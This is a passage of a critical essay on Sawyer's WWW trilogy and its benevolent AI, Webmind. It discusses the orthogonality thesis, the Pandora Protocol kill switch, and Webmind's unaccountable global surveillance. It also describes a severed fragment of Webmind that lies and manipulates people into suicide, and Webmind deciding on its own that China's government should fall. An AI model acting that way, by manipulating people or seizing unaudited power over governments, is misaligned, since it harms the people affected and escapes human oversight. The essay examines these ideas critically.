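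Webmind's kindness could still be plausible, because Bostrom's thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It would be true even if most intelligent minds were kind. But it does mean that Webmind's intelligence isn't enough to explain its values. In *Wonder*, Webmind says that it arrived at its ethics "through careful deliberation", but deliberation has to start from something one already cares about.

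The best evidence in the trilogy for a link between intelligence and morality is again the part of Webmind that China cut off. Webmind says this part fell below a critical level of complexity and lost its compassion, while the larger part kept both its intelligence and its ethics. But the smaller part could still invent lies and talk people into suicide, so it had lost its concern for people but kept its skill at manipulating them, which is the sort of combination Bostrom warns about. Webmind adds that when the same thing happened in *Wake*, while its mind was far simpler, neither half felt any hatred, because neither felt any love. So when the smaller part lost its complexity in *Wonder*, it turned cruel rather than returning to Webmind's original indifference.

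### The defence of universal observation

Webmind's hopes for humanity also depend on watching people. At the end of *Watch* it blames humanity's worst crimes on unwatched places and promises "countless eyes, beholding all". The idea has some force, since abusers do rely on privacy and governments do hide massacres, as Beijing tries to in *Wake*. A reviewer in the Canadian magazine AE, quoted in *Review Excerpts*, welcomed Sawyer's suggestion that we stop mourning our lost privacy and embrace the benefits of a less private world. The same reviewer mentions a real case in which a man in Minnesota coaxed a depressed eighteen-year-old student in Ottawa online to kill herself. Someone who saw those messages in time might have saved her.

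Secrecy is only part of the explanation, though. In Rwanda in 1994, people killed their neighbours in broad daylight while the radio urged them on. Hannah Stark died in front of an audience that included Webmind. Matthews makes a related point about Sawyer's novels in general, that surveillance can deter people only if it is backed by enforcement. Shops with cameras still get robbed, and cameras may only move crime to places they don't cover. To prevent atrocities, Webmind would have to act reliably on what it saw, which would require power over everyone it watches.

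The only safeguard is Webmind's own restraint, which raises the question of who watches the watchers. Logos con carne compares benign oversight to a parent's care for a child, provided the parent is wise and trustworthy. But children grow up and leave home, and until then neighbours, teachers and courts can step in if a parent is unfit. People also need places to hide from bad governments. Sinanthropus could get word of the killings out of China under a false name only because the authorities couldn't see everything. If a government like that one ever controlled Webmind's surveillance, there would be no more dissidents like him.

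Sawyer had already imagined a safer arrangement. In *Hominids*, the first book of his Neanderthal trilogy, everyone wears a device that records everything they do, but the recordings go into an archive that normally stays locked. An adjudicator can open the records for the period in question only after someone makes an accusation and persuades the adjudicator that it is reasonable. Matthews regards this as both a limitation and a check on the people doing the watching. The system is imperfect, since the authorities can monitor a suspect directly before anything is proved, but it gives someone other than the watcher control over access to the archive, whereas Webmind has no adjudicator.

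## What the author, reviewers and scholars say of the optimism

Sawyer doesn't predict the future he describes in *Wonder*, and he once argued for something close to Colonel Hume's position. In March 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* warning that AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (molecular-scale engineering) could each be disastrous for humanity. Sawyer replied the same week in *The Globe and Mail* (2000). He thought we would be fools to give up genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which could cure diseases and end poverty, but he agreed with Joy about AI. "Thinking computers pose a real threat to the continued survival of our species," he wrote, and he accepted that we can and perhaps should slow their development.

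The article already contains the premise of the trilogy. Sawyer suggested that a computer consciousness might arise spontaneously from something complex that people had built for another purpose, such as the World Wide Web. He didn't expect it to be kind. He concluded that our business is "improving the human condition" and that silicon minds, which won't share that mission, are "rightly to be avoided". Ten years later, in *Watch*, he wrote about a silicon mind that adopts more or less that mission on the advice of a sixteen-year-old.

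Sawyer gave some of his reasons for the change in an interview with the *Ottawa Citizen* around the time of *Wake*, which Gizmodo's *Computers Smarter Than Humans Are Inevitable This Century, Says Sawyer* quotes at length. He said that science fiction had been teaching people for fifty years that computers are evil, and that he had done his share of it. He had begun to wonder whether the bad outcome was inevitable, and wanted to find "a new synthesis" in which people keep their freedom and individuality without being the cleverest beings on the planet. He also said that we are certain to face minds brighter than ours this century, whereas in 2000 he had thought that we could stop. Someone who no longer believes that has good reason to look for any future we might survive, even if he thinks the danger is just as great. Gizmodo's writer instead suggested building a small bomb into every computer,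 which is roughly the Pandora Protocol.

Before *Wonder* came out, Andrea Kail asked Sawyer in an interview for the magazine *Lightspeed* whether he believed any future AI would be benign. He said it would be foolish to think so. He was just as careful when he spoke to DiChario about whether we would survive superintelligence, saying, "I don't say we will, but we might". He hoped the trilogy would help provide a roadmap.

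He also told DiChario that the philosophy "absolutely" comes first. He works out his theme and arguments, then discovers the characters and plot twists that support them as he writes. This is a good way to write a novel, but it limits what the plot can prove. Sawyer likes to describe science fiction as a way of running tests on the human condition that would be unethical or impossible in real life. Unlike the results of a real experiment, Webmind's actions in *Wonder* could not have contradicted Sawyer's argument, because he chose the events to suit it.

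Sawyer told Kail that he also wrote a hopeful story because, if we have no "positive blueprint", the negative one becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Wonder* suggests how this could happen. People who expect Webmind to be hostile attack it, and the part of Webmind that China cuts off may turn cruel partly because of such attacks. But a frightening story can also make people careful enough to prevent what it describes, and a hopeful one can make them careless. Sawyer gave no evidence about which effect is stronger.

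In 2009 Sawyer had blamed frightening stories about self-aware machines for giving computers a bad name, but by January 2025 he was more worried that people had ignored such stories. *2025 Futurism with Sci‑Fi's Scion* (Kai and Sawyer, 2025) records a phone conversation between Sawyer and Jorah Kai, a Canadian novelist living in Chongqing. Sawyer complained that his colleagues had been warning about self-aware machines for nearly a century, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had decided to build one anyway. He saw no reason for the race to general AI except short-term profit, and said that a science fiction writer should be technology's critic and not its cheerleader. He was also working on a book called *Cassandra Dreaming*, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

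Kai then asked Sawyer whether a truly benevolent AI wouldn't fix a democracy that puts corporations ahead of the public, which is very close to the plot of *Wonder*. Sawyer called leaving government to a "black box" absurd, because nobody can trace how a neural network gets from its input to its output. The same objection applies to Webmind, whose reasoning nobody in the trilogy can inspect. Even if Webmind doesn't govern anyone, as Sawyer could reply, it decided that China's government should fall, and nobody could have audited that decision.

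Sawyer's view of the danger seems to have changed very little in twenty-five years, but he has changed his mind about whether anyone can stop the technology and what kind of story the public needs. *Wonder* also conflicts less with his recent statements than it might seem to, because nobody in the trilogy decides to build Webmind. A person can consistently think that we shouldn't create such a mind and that we might get along with one that emerged by accident.

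### Pollyanna and propaganda

Michel Basilières, who reviewed *Wonder* for the *National Post*, disliked what he called "Sawyer's Pollyanna faith in the benefits of technology". Pollyanna is the heroine of a 1913 children's novel who finds something to be glad about in everything. Basilières also thought some of the book's opinions bore an "eerie resemblance to the rankest propaganda".

The first charge is unfair to Sawyer's views on AI, but it fits some of his other views quite well. In The Globe and Mail in 2000, he predicted that nanotechnology would soon give everyone a machine that can make anything, reducing costs to zero and ending poverty. His worries about AI also don't prevent the book from being naively optimistic. Webmind's cures and inventions work or look likely to, and a government falls almost without a fight. The book isn't uniformly cheerful, since people die when China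 splits Webmind in two. But that disaster starts with an attack on Webmind, which makes it easy to conclude that technology would be fine if governments left it alone. Basilières is more right than wrong on this point.

The word "propaganda" is harder to defend, although the book contains a good deal of politics. Rick Gooding, reviewing the trilogy in *Canadian Literature* under the title *Posthuman in Waterloo*, describes its outlook as that of a left-of-centre Canadian whose examples are mostly American. Hobo's keeper, who lives with her same-sex partner in San Diego, gives readers a view of Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage. Caitlin's mother often discusses abortion and Republican attempts to restrict it. The *Globe and Mail*'s reviewer praised this side of the novel as "a healthy dose of social commentary and critique". Sci-Fi Bulletin's reviewer thought the large cast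 let Sawyer present different sides of an argument without becoming didactic, but Alex Hutchinson, in *The Walrus*, described the characters around Caitlin as "conveniently didactic".

A writer who starts from his arguments will probably produce some lectures, and readers differ in how much they mind. The charge of propaganda may fit some of the passages on American politics but not the book's treatment of AI, because propaganda usually leaves out the best opposing argument and Sawyer gives Hume a serious one.

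### The case for caution

Hutchinson mainly objected that Sawyer argued the case for caution badly in the first two volumes. He had a personal interest in the matter because he was finishing a doctorate in a field related to nanotechnology, one of the technologies Joy feared, when Joy's essay appeared, and he later continued his research at a National Security Agency laboratory. He disliked Sawyer's unsympathetic portrayal of the agency's scientists. Hume in particular reminded him of the trigger-happy general in *Dr. Strangelove*, and he pointed out that people don't have to be militarists to find the Pandora Protocol compelling. Hutchinson had also read Sawyer's 2000 article, and wondered why Sawyer was doing "such a lousy job" of presenting a case that Sawyer himself had made there.

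Hutchinson found most of the answer in *Wonder*. He says that within a few chapters Sawyer shows that Webmind could develop in several ways, some of them ugly, and Hume starts to sound much more reasonable. By the end Hutchinson had concluded that "it could have gone either way". He closes the review back on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, amazed that its fund for safe AI had raised only $2,010. Although *Wonder* has a happy ending, it seems to have left him more worried about AI, whereas Basilières complained that the book was too cheerful.

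Hutchinson also describes three dangers the foundation distinguishes: an AI might do evil because its creator told it to, rebel against its creators, or mean well and wipe us out by mistake. The foundation considered rebellion the least likely, yet that is the danger *Wake* and *Watch* argue against. *Wonder* adds a cruel fragment of Webmind but doesn't address the danger of a well-meaning mistake. Webmind never causes a catastrophe in the trilogy by pursuing its goal too literally.

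Hutchinson sees Hume and Caitlin as two sides of an unfinished debate, not as villain and hero. His view falls between that of the AE reviewer, who saw no villains, and that of the Calgary Herald reviewer, who saw Hume as one. Ian Randall Strock of SF Site, whose review appears in *Review Excerpts*, was more optimistic and wrote that "even bad guys will learn it's more fun to be good".

This disagreement affects what each reader thinks the book is warning about. The AE reviewer concluded that Sawyer wants us to fear the abuse of technology by governments and individuals, not the technology itself. Sawyer wrote almost the opposite about AI in 2000, when he expected the danger to come from the machine's own aims. Readers can dismiss the Pandora Protocol if Hume is simply a villain, but they have to answer him if he represents one side of a debate.

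### A mind that sounds like ours

Gooding is more concerned with whether Webmind is strange enough than with whether it is too kind. Webmind is the only character in the trilogy who narrates in the first person, and it has full command of language from the start. It brings up complicated concepts only to say that it doesn't understand them. Gooding compares this unfavourably with William Gibson's *Neuromancer* and M. T. Anderson's *Feed*, novels that disorient the reader through their style. He acknowledges that all science fiction writers struggle to represent non-human minds, but thinks Sawyer makes no serious attempt at it. He is also troubled by how casually Sawyer makes Webmind male.

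This complaint about style also bears on the optimism, because the books rely partly on Webmind's voice to persuade readers where they should rely on arguments. Readers easily trust a narrator who is polite, curious and fluent in their language. Bostrom worried that an artificial mind might share none of our motives, but a reader who has spent three books inside Webmind's head, and found it much like a human one, is unlikely to take that possibility seriously.

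Sawyer's defenders can answer in part that, by the time of *Wonder*, Webmind has learned English from Victorian novels and talked with millions of people, so it might well sound human. They could also read the early passages as memories that Webmind put into words later. But a mind that learned to write from such novels would sound considerate whether it was or not. Allen Adams of *The Maine Edge*, a newspaper in Bangor, did not share Gooding's disappointment and thought Webmind was perhaps the most fully realised AI in science fiction.

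Gooding also found the minor characters formulaic, Caitlin too self-assured to have much growing up to do, and Hobo's story implausible for older readers. He expected the formulaic ending to disappoint some people. A predictable ending is more of a problem in this trilogy than in most adventure stories, because the suspense depends on whether Webmind will turn out well. If the genre requires a happy ending, Webmind's good behaviour follows from that and is little evidence about minds. Still, Gooding called the trilogy "very readable", admired its pacing and the way Sawyer connects so many plots, and thought that for most readers its strengths would more than make up for its faults.

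### How far to trust the praise

Most of the published praise for *Wonder* is easiest to find on Sawyer's website, which excerpts the kindest parts of the reviews. In *Review Excerpts*, Don Sakers of *Analog*, which had serialised *Wake*, calls the novel a starting point for speculation about ethics and consciousness and "Robert J. Sawyer at his very best". *Library Journal*'s reviewer found "a clear look at many sides of a timely issue". Paul Goat Allen, writing for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, welcomed a hopeful book in a genre full of gloom, though he added that the trilogy doesn't show humankind at its best.

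In *The Globe and Mail loves Wonder*, Sawyer (2011) quoted only the beginning and end of the newspaper's review and said he liked both. The reviewer opened by proposing that Canadian critics stop introducing Sawyer as a Canadian science fiction writer, since everyone ought to know who he is by now. The closing paragraphs praised his "genuine and realistic characters", whereas Gooding saw simple characters discussing big ideas.

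The excerpt from Hutchinson's review on Sawyer's site keeps the compliments and the suspense over whether Webmind will prove a blessing or a curse. It omits the "lousy job" remark and the conclusion that things could have gone either way. It also drops the word "short-lived" from Hutchinson's description of the *Flashforward* television series. The page does not mention Basilières or Gooding. Such selection is normal for an author's website, and there is no reason to think that the admirers were insincere, but the excerpts do not show that the critics were unanimous.

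Some of the praise came from people who already cared about the future of AI. In *The WWW Trilogy*, a review on his blog about the singularity, Danaylov (2011) gave the books ten out of ten for imagining people and a superintelligence living together in peace. The Machine Intelligence Foundation for Rights and Ethics, a non-profit in Washington State, gave the trilogy its Media Award, apparently for 2021, according to the science-fiction news site File 770 (2021), citing a press release. In the release, Sawyer says he felt it was important to portray a "win-win version" of the singularity, in which people keep their liberty, individuality and dignity.

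The foundation gives this prize for the best fictional portrayal of humans and machines thriving "in a cooperative peer relationship", so only a hopeful story could have won it. "Peer" is an odd word for Webmind, which can talk to millions of people at once and bring down a government. The award is evidence that the trilogy gave one group of advocates the story they wanted. Reviews are useful in the same limited way. They show how particular readers took the book, but not whether a real mind like Webmind would be kind, because the reviewers had only the novels to judge from and Sawyer decided what happens in them.

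The admirers also drew different lessons. David Miller, the foundation's president, said that our future depends on our welcoming and respecting conscious machines, whose arrival he considered nearly certain. Danaylov thought that the two sides avoid all-out conflict because of the AI, and "not because of the wisdom and peace-loving nature of humanity". The plot mostly supports Danaylov, since Webmind goes on helping people even though the Americans try to kill it and the Chinese cut it in two. The severed part's possible resentment gives Miller's view some support. But if Danaylov is right, the happy ending depends almost entirely on Webmind's character, and anyone who wanted to repeat it would need to know how to produce such a character.

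### Scholars on the Other and on Canada

The scholarship on the trilogy is also fairly friendly. Matthews and Robinson both gave their papers at a conference at McMaster University in September 2013. Sawyer (2013), in *McMaster conference absolutely wonderful*, says the event honoured the donation of his archives to the university and calls it one of the best weekends of his life. Of the twelve conference papers and talks in McMaster's *Science Fiction* collection, nine have Sawyer as a subject and one is by him. Scholars can be honest at an event like this, but they are less likely to attend it to argue that the guest of honour is wrong.

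Matthews argues that the core of Sawyer's morality is recognising yourself in "the Other", the critics' term for whoever seems alien to us. He contrasts Sawyer with writers of techno-thrillers such as Michael Crichton, whose new technologies always threaten to kill everyone. Matthews says we fear what we don't understand and stop being afraid once we understand it. That describes Caitlin's friendship with Webmind well, but not Hume, an AI expert who is afraid because of what he knows. It also can't be a general rule, since people who learn more about a virus or a con man often become more afraid.

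Other critics ask how far the trilogy is posthumanist, meaning that it stops treating human beings as the centre of everything. Gooding thinks that Hobo's demand to decide his own future challenges the usual assumption that human experience comes first. But Webmind's goal includes only human happiness, and the liberty, individuality and dignity that Sawyer wanted to preserve are old humanist values. DiChario's interview shows that this was deliberate. Sawyer complained that in the few stories where people survive superintelligence, they do it by uploading their minds or merging with machines, and he wanted us to survive with our essential humanity intact. His optimism is conservative in this sense, at least until the epilogue, by which time humanity has split into many species.

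The trilogy's politics are Canadian as well as left-of-centre. Gooding says that by choosing a Texan girl newly arrived in Ontario as his main character, Sawyer makes Canada look slightly strange to Canadians and distinctive to Americans. In May 2010, while working on *Wonder*, Sawyer told Matthews that Canadians are more aware that morality is subjective because Canada is a middle power and has always had to compromise. He said Americans fancied that they could go into another country and tell it how to do business from then on, but that historically they have rarely succeeded. In *Wonder*, Webmind succeeds in doing much the same thing to China.
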